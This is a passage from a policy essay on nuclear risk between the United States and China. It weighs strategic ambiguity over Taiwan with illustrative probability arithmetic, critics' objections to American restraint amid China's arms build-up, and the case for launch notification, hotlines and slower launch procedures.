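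The argument is reasonable, but the same doubts make a war more dangerous if it comes. Suppose the annual chance of war over Taiwan is 2 percent and such a war has a 5 percent chance of turning nuclear, for a nuclear risk of 0.1 percent a year. If ambiguity cuts the chance of war to 1.5 percent but doubles the chance that it turns nuclear, the risk rises to 0.15 percent. Ambiguity would have to halve the chance of war to keep the nuclear risk at 0.1 percent. Nobody has measured either effect. Someone who cares mainly about preventing a conventional war might still accept the higher nuclear risk.

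Critics also say that restraint would reward a rival for building more weapons, and that American concessions now might teach China that expansion works. Flatoff and Kimball report that an American official at the treaty review attacked China's build-up and called for multilateral talks. China's representative replied that the United States was trying to shift responsibility onto others, and that China had "no interest" in such talks. China's refusal to discuss its forces gives the United States little reason to limit its own.

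This is a good argument against giving up satellites, submarine hunting or missile defence without getting anything in return. Promises haven't provided much reassurance either. In May 2026 Trump and Xi agreed to build a relationship of "strategic stability", and South China Morning Post's *China and Russia warn US Golden Dome poses clear threat* reports that Beijing and Moscow denounced the American missile shield together days later. If Zhao is right that China's build-up is mainly about its political standing, even generous restraint on AI might not slow it.

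The objection is much weaker against launch notification, a working hotline or slower launch procedures. These measures give China no extra weapons and take no useful ones from the United States, and they would reduce the danger of a false alarm even if China kept building weapons.
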